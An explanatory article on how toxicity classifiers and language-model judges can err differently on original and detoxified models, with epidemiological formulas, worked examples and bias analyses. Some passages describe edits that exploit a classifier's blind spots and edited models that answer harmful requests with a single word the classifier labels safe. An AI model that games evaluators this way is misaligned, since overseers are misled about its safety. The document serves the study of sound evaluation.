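# Toxicity classifiers and edited language models that share errors: differential misclassification and how to correct it

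## What does a toxicity classifier measure when a model has been edited?

Detoxification modifies a language model so that it produces less toxic text. Researchers usually judge its success with a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how toxic a text is. They give the same prompts to the model before and after the modification, score both sets of outputs, and take a lower score to mean less harm. This inference is justified only if the classifier errs at the same rates on the text of both models. If the modification has also changed how often the classifier errs, the fall in the score reflects both a change in the model's behaviour and a change in measurement error. Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification, and they meet it when a test works better on one group of patients than on another.

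### What the score stands for

Much of this research takes its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate their comment sections. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition depends on how a reader reacts, so it covers slurs and insults but leaves out much that a safety team would count as harm, such as courteous instructions for a crime.

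The classifier learns this notion from people. According to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), between three and ten crowdworkers marked whether each training comment was toxic. The training target was the share who said yes, so a comment that six of ten raters called toxic received 0.6. Jigsaw trained its models on millions of these comments to predict that share for unrated text. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that the rating scheme was looser than the published definition. The definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave the discussion, but the rating scheme accepted either one alone. A high score therefore predicts that a large share of raters would call the comment toxic under the looser scheme if they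 read it without the surrounding conversation.

Studies count toxic outputs by applying a threshold to the classifier's score. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, count an output as toxic when its Perspective score is 0.5 or higher. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, defend the same threshold on the grounds that labels at 0.5 agree with human raters 88% of the time and that calibration makes 0.5 the point above which a text is more likely toxic than not. Others use 0.7, which the maintainers of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, suggest in a GitHub thread as a starting point to adjust depending on one's tolerance for false alarms and misses.

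Hartmann and colleagues object that the scores have no such stable meaning, because Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Both descriptions can be true, but the probability that a score implies depends on how common toxic text is. Suppose a score is an accurate probability when half of all texts are toxic. If only one in ten outputs is toxic, and the outputs are otherwise similar, then by Bayes' rule a score of 0.5 implies a probability of one in ten, and a score of 0.7 implies about one in five. A successful edit makes toxic outputs rarer, so the same score implies a lower probability of toxicity after the edit than before.

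### How developers edit a model

Developers can try to reduce a model's toxicity at almost any stage. They can filter toxic text out of the training data or rewrite it, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes. They can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on acceptable text or on people's preferences between outputs; *CausalDetox* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization among the methods. They can change selected weights or neurons. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests one such method, which compares the model's internal states on safe and unsafe inputs to find where to make the change. They can steer the model, which means shifting its internal activations away from toxic directions as it generates text, without changing its weights. They can also lower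 the probability of risky words during generation or withhold finished text that a filter flags. For measurement, the "edited model" is the whole system that produces the final text, including any filter.

### The evaluators in use in 2026

An evaluator is whatever labels the outputs to measure the effect of an edit: a classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or a person. Jigsaw's classifier, Perspective, has long been the default. Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that use it to evaluate language models and 29 that use it to filter training data. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* reports that it reaches more than 1,000 partners in 18 languages. Perspective is still in service in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as its last day and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped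 accepting new usage requests after February.

None of the likely replacements is neutral. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service while keeping the same name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two classifiers with downloadable weights, take their definition of harm from a policy that the user writes. Many studies now use a general-purpose language model instead. For example, Dong and colleagues use Google's gemini-2.0-flash to label answers in nine languages as safe or unsafe.

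Gugg and colleagues ran the responses of five models through four classifiers, each the standard evaluator for some benchmark. They measured agreement between the classifiers with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was below 0.20 for most pairs of classifiers, and the highest value was 0.38. Some disagreement is expected, since one of the classifiers detects refusals to answer and another detects hate speech, but it still means that a percentage of "harmful" outputs can't be interpreted without knowing which classifier produced it.

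A single evaluator can also change during a study. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a new architecture for the service, and Jigsaw retrained its models without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when other researchers used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of some 100,000 text openings, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. A team that compared an old score for its original model with a new score for its edited model could therefore report a fall in toxicity that no edit had caused. For this reason, Saglam and Kalogerias rescored every method they compared.

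### The comparison as a trial with two arms

When the same version of one evaluator scores both models, the comparison works like a clinical trial. The original model is the control arm, the edited model is the treatment arm, and the outcome is whether each output is toxic. Both models receive the same prompts. Saglam and Kalogerias, for instance, have each model generate three continuations of every prompt, each 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Because the prompts are identical, they cannot explain a difference between the arms, but errors in measuring the outcome can.

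To measure those errors, researchers compare the evaluator's labels with reference labels, which they treat as the truth and usually get from human raters. Reference labels can be wrong too. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even experts reasonably disagree, and that some researchers may prefer not to treat the human label as final in every dispute. If we take the reference labels as correct for now, every output falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are toxic.

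| | Truly toxic | Truly non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as toxic | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- Sensitivity, which machine learning calls recall, is the share of truly toxic outputs that the evaluator flags: 80/100 = 0.80.
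- Specificity is the share of truly non-toxic outputs that it leaves unflagged: 855/900 = 0.95.
- Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged outputs that are truly toxic: 80/125 = 0.64.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, here 0.75. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that flags toxic and non-toxic text equally often.

Sensitivity and specificity are each computed from one column of the table, but positive predictive value (precision) uses both, so it depends on how common toxicity is. Suppose an edit cuts the toxic outputs from 100 to 20 and leaves sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The evaluator now flags 16 toxic outputs and 49 harmless ones, and its precision drops from 0.64 to 0.25. A drop in precision between the arms therefore doesn't show that the evaluator's error rates have changed. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are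 correct, is also a poor guide, because an evaluator that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time in the edited arm.

Some failures of an edit don't appear in the table. Dong and colleagues found edited models that answered harmful requests by repeating a single word, which safety classifiers typically label as safe. The label is correct in a narrow sense, since the word is not toxic, but it can lead people to think the edit made the model safer when it actually broke the model.

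### Errors that differ between the arms

Misclassification is non-differential when the evaluator has the same sensitivity and specificity in both arms, and differential when either one differs. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* draws the same distinction for health research, covering errors in both outcomes and exposures. Non-differential error usually makes an effect look smaller than it is, while differential error can exaggerate, hide or reverse it.

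A fixed classifier does not guarantee non-differential error. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examines this issue for language models that judge successive versions of software agents, and distinguishes equal treatment on each task from equal overall error rates. Once the true outcome is fixed, a judge may treat both versions' outputs alike on any given task and still have different overall error rates for the two versions, because they succeed and fail on different tasks.

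The same can happen with toxicity. Imagine a classifier that catches 90% of toxic replies to prompts that draw open slurs, and 30% of toxic replies to prompts that draw veiled insults. The original model gives 80 toxic replies to the slur prompts and 20 to the veiled ones, so the classifier catches 78 of 100. After an edit removes most of the slurs, the model gives 20 toxic replies to each type of prompt, and the classifier catches 24 of 40. Its overall sensitivity has fallen from 0.78 to 0.60, although the classifier is unchanged and its sensitivity on any given prompt is the same for both models. This counts as differential misclassification because the overall rates, rather than the rates for each prompt, bias a comparison of the two models' flagged shares.

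A single accuracy figure for a whole study can hide differences in error rates between its arms. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) checked an automatic scorer that looked for unsupported claims in answers to questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Over all six prompt conditions, the scorer had an F1 (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.916, which most readers would take to mean that it worked well. Its false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another. These rates come from 1 error in 38 answers and 7 in 21, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates, so the example is better evidence that pooled figures can hide a gap than that this scorer had one. The study also compared prompts rather than models, and another language model supplied the reference labels.

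In some medical studies, researchers could check their data against a more accurate source. *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* (Nouri, Zare and Ayatollahi, 2013) uses data from a well-known study of sudden infant death syndrome and mothers' use of antibiotics during pregnancy. Researchers interviewed the mothers about their drug use and checked the answers of 428 of them against medical records.

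| | Infant died: use on record | Infant died: no use on record | Controls: use on record | Controls: no use on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother reported use | 29 | 22 | 21 | 12 |
| Mother reported no use | 17 | 143 | 16 | 168 |

The interview had a sensitivity of 0.63 (29 of 46) for mothers whose infant had died and 0.57 (21 of 37) for controls. Specificity was 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. The bereaved mothers reported more of the use that was in their records, but also more use that was not. A likely reason is recall bias. A mother looking for an explanation searches her memory harder and is readier to answer yes. In groups this small, the difference in sensitivity could easily be chance; the difference in specificity is somewhat less likely to be. Youden's J is 0.50 in both groups, so comparing it between groups would not have revealed the problem. Use was 9 percentage points more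 common among the bereaved mothers in the interviews, but 5 points more common in the records.

*Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios* (Burstyn and Luta, 2025) discusses a newer case with payroll records as the reference. Among women who had worked night shifts, 86% of those with breast cancer reported it, compared with 81% of controls.

In both of these studies, the error is in the exposure (the antibiotics or the night work), and the researchers know who became ill. With an edited model, the developer knows which model wrote each output, and the error is in the outcome. A closer parallel is a vaccine study in which the test for infection is not equally sensitive in the two groups. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* simulated this problem. When the test missed a larger share of infections among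 the vaccinated than among the unvaccinated, the vaccine looked more protective than it was, and the opposite pattern made it look less protective. Similarly, if a classifier misses a larger share of the edited model's toxic outputs than of the original's, the flagged share can fall even when the toxic share has not. The classifier's scores alone cannot show whether a reported improvement reflects less toxic output or less detection.

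## How large a difference in error rates can create or hide an effect?

Simple arithmetic that long predates language models shows how large an apparent improvement a difference in error rates can create. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross asked how misclassification affects the conclusions of an ordinary significance test on a two-by-two table. One of his examples resembles a toxicity classifier with a threshold. Researchers running a large survey cannot get a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent, so they score people on a mental health scale and sort them by whether they fall above or below a cut-off. Copeland and colleagues took up the same question for ratios of risks in 1977.

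### From the true share to the measured share

Let p be the share of a model's outputs that are truly toxic, Se the classifier's sensitivity on those outputs and Sp its specificity. The classifier flags a fraction Se of the toxic outputs and a fraction 1 − Sp of the harmless ones, so

measured share = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, use the same expression for diagnostic codes that hospitals record mainly for billing. The expression holds exactly for each arm as a whole, even if the classifier catches slurs more often than veiled insults, because Se is the average over the toxic outputs in that arm.

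Subtracting p gives the signed error, which is the share of false alarms minus the share of misses:

signed error = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se)p.

False positives raise the measured toxic share and false negatives lower it, so the two can cancel. Goldstein and colleagues show that they do when the true toxic share is p = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp). For a sensitivity (Se) of 0.80 and a specificity (Sp) of 0.98, p is 9.1%. At that share, the measured total is correct even though the classifier mislabels more than 3% of all outputs. A measured share close to the true one is therefore poor evidence that the labels are accurate.

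For a comparison of two models, the bias is the signed error in the edited arm minus the signed error in the original arm:

measured effect = true effect + (signed error, edited − signed error, original).

Signed errors cancel in the comparison between the original and edited models if they are equal. Equal error rates usually don't make the signed errors equal, because the signed error also depends on p, and a successful edit changes p.

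### One fall in the score, two explanations

Suppose that each model produces 10,000 outputs and that 10% of the original model's outputs are toxic. The table shows what the classifier would report for the original model and for three possible edited models.

| | Truly toxic | Se | Sp | Toxic outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 800 | 180 | 9.80% |
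| Edited: no less toxic, sensitivity halved | 10% | 0.40 | 0.98 | 400 | 180 | 5.80% |
| Edited: half as toxic, same error rates | 5% | 0.80 | 0.98 | 400 | 190 | 5.90% |
| Edited: half as toxic, more false alarms | 5% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 400 | 665 | 10.65% |

When sensitivity halves and nothing else changes, the measured share drops from 9.8% to 5.8%. A paper would report a 41% reduction in toxicity, although the edit removed none. The original arm has 180 false alarms and 200 misses, which nearly cancel and leave a signed error of −0.2 percentage points. The edited arm also has 180 false alarms but 600 misses, for a signed error of −4.2 points. The −4.0-point difference between these errors accounts for the entire reported effect.

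If an edit really halved toxicity and left the error rates unchanged, the measured share would be 5.9%. The gap between 5.8% and 5.9% is ten outputs in 10,000, less than half the standard error of either figure. A larger sample would not reliably separate the two cases, because the measured shares would be identical if the sensitivity were 0.41 instead of 0.40. The two edited models differ in the outputs that the classifier left unflagged, which include 600 toxic outputs for one model and 100 for the other.

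The last row shows the opposite mistake. The edit halves toxicity, but the classifier now flags 7% of harmless outputs instead of 2%. The measured share of toxic outputs therefore rises to 10.65%, and a team that trusted the score would abandon an effective edit.

### What equal error rates do to a comparison

Rearranging the formula for the measured share gives (1 − Sp) + J·p, where J is Youden's J. If both arms have the same sensitivity and specificity, the first term disappears when one arm is subtracted from the other:

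measured difference = J × true difference.

The classifier in the example has J = 0.78, so if its error rates are the same in both arms, a true fall of 5 points appears as 3.9. Under the same condition, an edit with no effect gives a measured difference of zero, apart from sampling noise, and a real effect keeps its direction as long as J is positive. Real effects are harder to detect, though. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, a study needs about 1.7 times as many outputs to detect the halving with this classifier as it would with perfect labels. Quade, Lachenbruch and colleagues, in *Effects of misclassifications on statistical inferences in epidemiology*, call the loss of power from low sensitivity and specificity potentially catastrophic, and warn that it can change dramatically if the error rates shift even slightly along with the rate under study.

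Many papers report a relative reduction instead of a difference, and ratios behave differently. If the classifier raises no false alarms, the measured shares are simply Se·p in each arm, and a common Se cancels from their ratio. A classifier that caught only 40% of toxic outputs would still report a halving as a halving. Ii, Hiro and Nakazuru (2022), in *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, give a formula for the case where there are some false alarms. Write R for the true ratio of the edited model's toxic share to the original's, p₀ for the original's toxic share, and L for Se/(1 − Sp), the number of times likelier the classifier is to flag a toxic output than a harmless one. Then

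measured ratio = R + (1 − R) / (1 + p₀(L − 1)).

Here L is 40, and the true ratio of 0.50 appears as 0.60. If only 1% of the original model's outputs are toxic, the same classifier makes the same halving appear as a ratio of 0.86, because most of the outputs it flags are false alarms. Perfect sensitivity would lower that ratio only to 0.84, but a specificity of 0.999 would lower it to 0.56, much closer to the true value. How close to 1 specificity needs to be therefore depends on how rare toxic outputs are, and after years of safety training they are often rare.

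Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rely on this property of ratios in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They showed nine image-reading models politically sensitive subjects, or named the subjects, and had two language models judge whether each of the 21,708 answers advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers. Against the experts' majority verdict, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had a sensitivity of 0.44 and raised 3 false alarms. Yang and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds but defend their odds ratios, arguing that a sensitivity shared by both sides of a comparison cancels.

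The argument is broadly sound, but it requires more than a low false-alarm count. For an odds ratio, the outcome must also be rare. The main judge flagged 16.0% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.9% of answers to English ones. Dividing both by 0.44 puts the true rates near 36% and 13%, which raises the odds ratio from about 3.1 to 3.7 but leaves the ratio of the two rates at 2.7. False alarms also matter when the judge flags few answers. The 3 false alarms came from about 160 answers that the experts had not flagged, a rate of roughly 2%. For non-Chinese models answering in English, the judge flagged only 1.6% of answers, so false alarms alone could account for all of those flags.

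The assumption of a shared sensitivity looks weakest in the comparison between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Opus 4.7 found the official narrative 3.2 times as often in answers from Chinese models as in answers from non-Chinese models, while the second judge, GPT-5.5, found it 1.6 times as often. Both judges labelled every answer, and their overall sensitivities were almost the same (0.44 and 0.46). If the conditions for cancellation had held for both judges, their ratios would have been the same, so at least one judge must have had different error rates for the two groups of models, or too many false alarms to ignore. The experts' labels on the small sample gave a ratio of 1.6. Yang and colleagues therefore report that the direction of the difference is robust but its size depends on the judge.

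### What unequal error rates do

Researchers who dismiss measurement error because it only makes their estimates conservative are assuming that error rates are equal. Approximate equality isn't enough. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which error that is only roughly non-differential pushes an estimate away from zero. In the running example, if specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.992 while toxicity halves, the measured fall is 5.0 points, compared with 3.9 if specificity stays constant. This 1.2-point rise in specificity removes the conservative bias, and any further rise would exaggerate the effect.

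Goldstein and colleagues go further and call differential error the most defensible default assumption within the range of uncertainty about the error rates. Validation studies are usually too small to establish that the rates are equal. The rates can also differ by chance, or because a continuous quantity has been split into two categories, as happens with every toxicity threshold.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, separates the two effects of a judge's errors in a single formula. The paper concerns companies that use a language model as a judge to decide whether to release a change to a product, so the outcome there is a good answer rather than a toxic one, but the algebra is the same. Write J₀ for Youden's J in the original arm and p₁ for the true share in the edited arm. Then

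measured change = J₀ × true change + (change in Se) × p₁ − (change in Sp) × (1 − p₁).

The first term is the familiar shrinkage. The other two make up the distortion, and they can have either sign.

In Schultzberg's example, a judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. A change to the product raises the true share of good answers by 2.0 points, to 65%, but the judge's sensitivity is 3 points lower for good answers in the new system's style. Shrinkage reduces the gain to 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7 points. The lower sensitivity then subtracts 0.03 × 65%, or 1.95 points, leaving a measured loss of 0.25 points. Few validation studies are large enough to detect the 3-point difference in sensitivity that turned this real gain into a measured loss.

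More data does not help. In a similar case with 1,000 tasks per arm and a true gain of 1.6 points, Schultzberg calculates that the judge's verdicts would show a loss 58% of the time. Adding tasks would push that figure towards 100%, because the expected difference between the arms in the judge's verdicts is negative.

By the formula, a true gain appears as a loss exactly when the distortion is negative and larger in magnitude than the shrunken gain. When the aim is to reduce toxicity, an edit that works appears to backfire when the distortion is positive and exceeds J₀ times the true fall. That product is 3.9 points in the running example. If sensitivity is unchanged, specificity has to drop by just over 4 points, to below 0.939, before the measured share starts to rise.

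The formula weights a change in sensitivity by the toxic share of the edited model's outputs, and a change in specificity by the non-toxic share. When 10% of the outputs are toxic, a one-point change in specificity moves the measured toxic share as much as a nine-point change in sensitivity. When 5% are toxic, it moves the measured share as much as a nineteen-point change in sensitivity. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference*, a study of medical screening, likewise attributes most of the bias to false-positive rates, especially the difference between them. In Schultzberg's example, 3 points of sensitivity were enough because the outcome was common. For a rare kind of toxicity, either a large loss of sensitivity or a small gain in specificity is needed to produce a false fall.

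Schultzberg also asks what remains if a team knows the judge's accuracy on the original system and can only put a cap on how far either error rate has moved. The distortion can't exceed the cap, so the true change must lie between

(measured change − cap)/J₀ and (measured change + cap)/J₀.

With a cap of 3 points, the reported loss of 0.25 is compatible with anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2, so the judge's result gives almost no information about the direction of the effect.

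For toxicity this interval can be wider than necessary. Suppose that in the running example the change in each error rate is capped at 5 points. The measured fall of 4.0 points then gives an interval that runs from a large true fall to a true rise of 1.3 points. But a rise of 1.3 points would require specificity to increase from 0.98 to 1.03, which is impossible. Schultzberg notes that every value in the interval is attainable only if the cap is small enough to keep all the rates between 0 and 1. In the worst possible case, sensitivity is 0.75 and specificity is 1, so the edited model's toxic share is at most 0.058/0.75, or 7.7%, and the true fall is at least 2.3 points.

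### How wrong would the classifier have to be?

A team that has only the classifier's scores can still calculate what error rates would produce the reported improvement if there were no real one, and then judge whether those rates are plausible.

Suppose the team accepts a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 for the original model. The measured 9.8% then implies a true toxic share of (0.098 − 0.02)/0.78 = 10%. If the edited model is just as toxic and specificity has not changed, its measured share of 5.8% requires

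Se × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.058,

so Se = 0.40. This is the tipping point. At any higher sensitivity the edit did some good, and at any lower one it made the model more toxic.

The tipping point changes if specificity also changed. The table gives, for several values of the edited arm's specificity, the sensitivity at which misclassification alone would explain the whole fall.

| Specificity in the edited arm | Sensitivity at which toxicity has not fallen |
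|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.58 |

An edited model that writes blander text may well trigger fewer false alarms, so the lower rows matter as much as the row for 0.98. If there are no false alarms, a drop in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.58 is enough.

The fall in sensitivity needed to explain the result depends more on the assumed specificity than on the sensitivity assumed for the original model. If the original model's sensitivity is 0.60 or 0.90 instead of 0.80, the implied toxic share changes, but sensitivity must still fall by about half, provided specificity is 0.98 in both arms. If specificity is 0.95 in both arms, false alarms make up more of both measured shares, so less of the original 9.8% is real toxicity and sensitivity would have to fall by nearly four fifths.

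An edit could halve a classifier's sensitivity, but how likely this is depends on what kind of text the edit leaves behind. The imaginary classifier from the previous section catches 90% of toxic replies that contain open slurs and 30% of those that contain veiled insults. Its sensitivity is 0.80 when five sixths of the toxic replies are slurs, and 0.40 when only one sixth are. An edit could cause that drop by replacing slurs with veiled insults while leaving the model equally toxic, although the replacement would have to be nearly complete. The judge in Yang and colleagues' study had a similarly low sensitivity of 0.44, but its task was more interpretive, and the experts themselves often disagreed.

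### A bound on the ratio

VanderWeele and Li (2018), in *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error*, point out that an analysis with four separate error rates is hard to interpret, because so many combinations of them would erase the effect. They reduce the problem to two ratios. One is the edited arm's sensitivity divided by the original arm's, and the other is the edited arm's false-positive rate divided by the original arm's. If toxicity did not rise, then

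true ratio ≤ measured ratio / (the smaller of those two ratios).

To prove the bound, let k be the smaller ratio. The edited arm's measured share is at least k times what the original arm's error rates would have given for the same outputs. If both arms had the original arm's error rates, false alarms could shrink the measured relative fall in toxicity but not enlarge it. Multiplying these two inequalities gives the bound.

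In the running example, the measured ratio is 5.8/9.8 = 0.59. If neither the sensitivity nor the false-positive rate fell by more than a fifth, the true ratio is at most 0.59/0.8 = 0.74, a reduction of at least 26%. For the true effect to be zero, at least one of the two error ratios must be 0.59 or lower. VanderWeele and Li suggest reporting this figure along with the error ratio at which the confidence interval would just include no effect. If all outputs are independent, the 95% interval for the measured ratio runs from 0.54 to 0.65, so an error ratio of 0.65 would make the result inconclusive.

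The bound requires only a limit on how the error rates changed, not the rates themselves. It also assumes that toxicity did not rise. This doesn't make the argument circular when the bound is below 1 and the classifier does better than chance on the original model, because a rise in toxicity would then have made the measured ratio at least k, and the measured ratio is lower than that. To attribute the result to the edit, an analyst must also rule out other differences between the arms, which identical prompts largely do.

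The drawback of this simple bound is that the smaller ratio is often the one for false positives, which can be volatile. When specificity rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the false-positive rate halves and the bound becomes 0.59/0.5 = 1.18. Because this is above 1, it does not guarantee a real reduction. The preceding table shows that sensitivity would still have to drop to 0.49 in this case to explain the result. For the effect to vanish, at least one of the two ratios must be 0.59 or lower, but this is sufficient only when sensitivity and the false-positive rate fall by the same proportion.

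VanderWeele and Li compare their result with the E-value, a similar measure for confounding, in which a hidden factor influences both the treatment and the outcome in an observational study. To explain away a risk ratio of 1.1, such a factor would need an association of 1.43 with each of them, whereas differential measurement error would need a ratio of only 1.1.

### Simulating the unknown error rates

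Both the tipping point and the bound leave the reader to judge how plausible a given error rate is. Probabilistic bias analysis builds that judgement into the calculation by replacing each unknown rate with a probability distribution. Ghoreishi, Kurth and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes*, set out the procedure for survey data. For two language models it would run as follows:

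1. Choose a distribution for the sensitivity and the specificity in each arm. Ghoreishi and colleagues use beta distributions, which range from 0 to 1, and base them on counts from a validation sample. Without such a sample, the analyst must turn to earlier studies or expert opinion.
2. Draw one value from each distribution.
3. Work back from each measured share to the toxic share that those values imply, (measured share − (1 − Sp))/J.
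4. Calculate the probability that a flagged output is toxic and the probability that an unflagged one is, separately for each arm, and use these to assign every output a simulated true label at random.
5. Compute the ratio of toxic shares from the simulated labels.
6. Add random sampling error, by a draw based on the standard error of that ratio.
7. Repeat many times (Ghoreishi and colleagues use 100,000 repetitions) and report the median and the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

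Some draws are impossible because they imply a negative number of toxic outputs. For example, if the specificity drawn for the edited arm were 0.94, the classifier would flag 6% of a model's outputs even if none were toxic, but it flagged only 5.8%. Analysts commonly discard such draws, but Goldstein and colleagues object that this treats all the remaining draws as equally credible, when some fit the data much better than others. As a stopgap, they weight each result by how well it fits the data, but they regard a full Bayesian analysis as the proper solution.

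Ghoreishi and colleagues studied the association between a vegetarian diet and low bone density in 11,180 American adults, 2.2% of whom called themselves vegetarian. Judged against what people reported eating over one or two days, self-description had a sensitivity of 32% and a specificity of 98%. The conventional analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.11, with an interval that included no effect. When the researchers corrected for misclassification and assumed the same error rates for people with and without low bone density, the odds ratio rose to 2.16 (interval 1.06 to 4.94). When they let the error rates differ between the two groups, it was 1.33 (interval 0.45 to 3.54). The same survey thus supports either a doubling of the odds or no clear association, depending on an assumption about error rates that the uncorrected answers could not test.

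An analyst comparing two models must also decide how strongly the two arms' error rates are correlated. The same classifier labels both, so if it is unusually sensitive on one model's outputs, it probably is on the other's. Ghoreishi and colleagues found that a correlation of 0.8 between the arms' error rates narrowed the intervals without altering the results. With edited models, however, assuming a strong correlation comes close to assuming that error is non-differential, which is the point in dispute.

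A simplified version of the running example shows how much the result depends on the sensitivities the analyst assumes. It fixes the original model's toxic share at 10% and specificity at 0.98 in both arms, and ignores sampling error, so only the edited arm's sensitivity is uncertain. If the analyst considers every value from 0.60 to 0.80 equally likely, the median result is a 44% fall in toxicity, and the middle 95% of results run from a 35% fall to a 51% fall. If the analyst widens that range to 0.30 to 0.80, the median is a 28% fall, the middle 95% run from a 30% rise to a 50% fall, and there is a 20% probability that the edit did not reduce toxicity. Given the classifier's scores, the edit reduced toxicity only if the sensitivity is above 0.40. The 20% comes entirely from the analyst's choice of range, a fifth of which lies below 0.40.

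## How does an edit come to exploit a classifier's errors?

The range of sensitivities an analyst should consider for an edited model depends on how its developers edited it. If they didn't use a classifier, the classifier's error rates can still change, but only as a side effect. If they used a classifier to help choose what to change, the edit tends to remove the toxic text that the classifier detects and leave the rest. The text it misses then makes up a larger share of the remaining toxicity, so the classifier becomes less sensitive, as do other evaluators that miss similar text.

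### Where a classifier enters an edit

Developers can use a classifier at five points:

- **Choosing training text.** The classifier removes passages from the training data or marks them for rewriting. The model still learns from toxic passages that the classifier misses, and loses harmless ones that it flags.
- **Giving reward.** In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, the classifier scores them, and training makes the outputs with good scores more likely. A toxic output that the classifier misses earns as much as a harmless one.
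- **Locating what to change.** Developers compare the model's internal activity on toxic and non-toxic text, and edit the neurons or directions that differ. If a classifier supplied the labels, the toxicity it misses counts as non-toxic or drops out of the comparison.
- **Setting the strength.** Developers try several versions of the edit and keep one with a low toxicity score and acceptable fluency.
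- **Filtering outputs.** The classifier withholds or replaces finished text, or lowers the probability of risky words during generation.

Two methods from 2026 combine these uses. *CausalDetox* edits attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The models it edits have roughly a thousand heads each. Finding the heads that matter for toxicity requires toxic and non-toxic versions of the same sentence. People wrote the non-toxic versions for one of the method's three datasets, ParaDetox, and the language model Vicuna-13B wrote both versions for the other two. The method ranks the heads by an estimate of how much the toxicity label depends on each one, then shifts the activity of the top-ranked heads towards their average activity on non-toxic text.

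The edit is built without a toxicity classifier, although it does reflect Vicuna's version of a toxic paraphrase. The developers used a classifier when they set the edit's strength. They compared different numbers of heads and sizes of shift using Detoxify's toxicity score, perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) and a fluency rating from 0 to 2 by GPT-4o-mini. The most aggressive setting for LLaMA-3-8B cut the mean toxicity score on ParaDetox to 0.01, but fluency fell to 0.45. They adopted a milder setting with a toxicity score of 0.36 and a fluency of 1.37.

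Detoxify also produced the main results, so the same classifier guided the choice of setting and measured its success. The optimisation was weak, because the published comparison for ParaDetox covers only six settings per model. A small blinded human check also found an effect in the same direction. Even so, choosing the setting with the best of several noisy scores tends to make it look better than it is. For Qwen-7B, the six toxicity scores lie between 0.38 and 0.44 with no clear pattern, and the adopted setting has the lowest.

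A classifier has a larger part in the method that Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* They build the edit in four steps:

1. The model continues 2,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier scores each continuation from 0 to 1.
2. They remove or mask one token at a time and score the continuation again. If the score drops by at least 0.5, they label that token toxic.
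3. For each toxic token, they calculate which change to the model's final hidden state (the numbers from which it computes the next token) would most increase that token's probability. They keep the 1,024 directions that best summarise these changes.
4. While the model generates text, they subtract part of the hidden state's component in those directions.

The second step limits the edit to toxicity that the classifier can detect. A score can drop by 0.5 only if it starts at 0.5 or higher, so a toxic continuation that the classifier scores below 0.5 contributes nothing to the edit. A hostile sentence also contributes nothing if its score stays high whichever single word is removed. Singh and colleagues score whole continuations because they argue that toxic meaning often emerges only from the whole, but they derive their directions from single tokens.

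The strength of the edit was chosen for each model by weighing toxicity against perplexity, and Detoxify provided the final scores. On Mistral-7B, the edit lowered the mean score from 50.4% to 31.4%. A variant lowered it to 28.6%, using a small additional classifier that takes the hidden state as input and triggers the edit only when it predicts a toxic token.

Here one classifier builds the edit and another scores it. This is better than using the same classifier for both, but how much better depends on whether the two make different mistakes.

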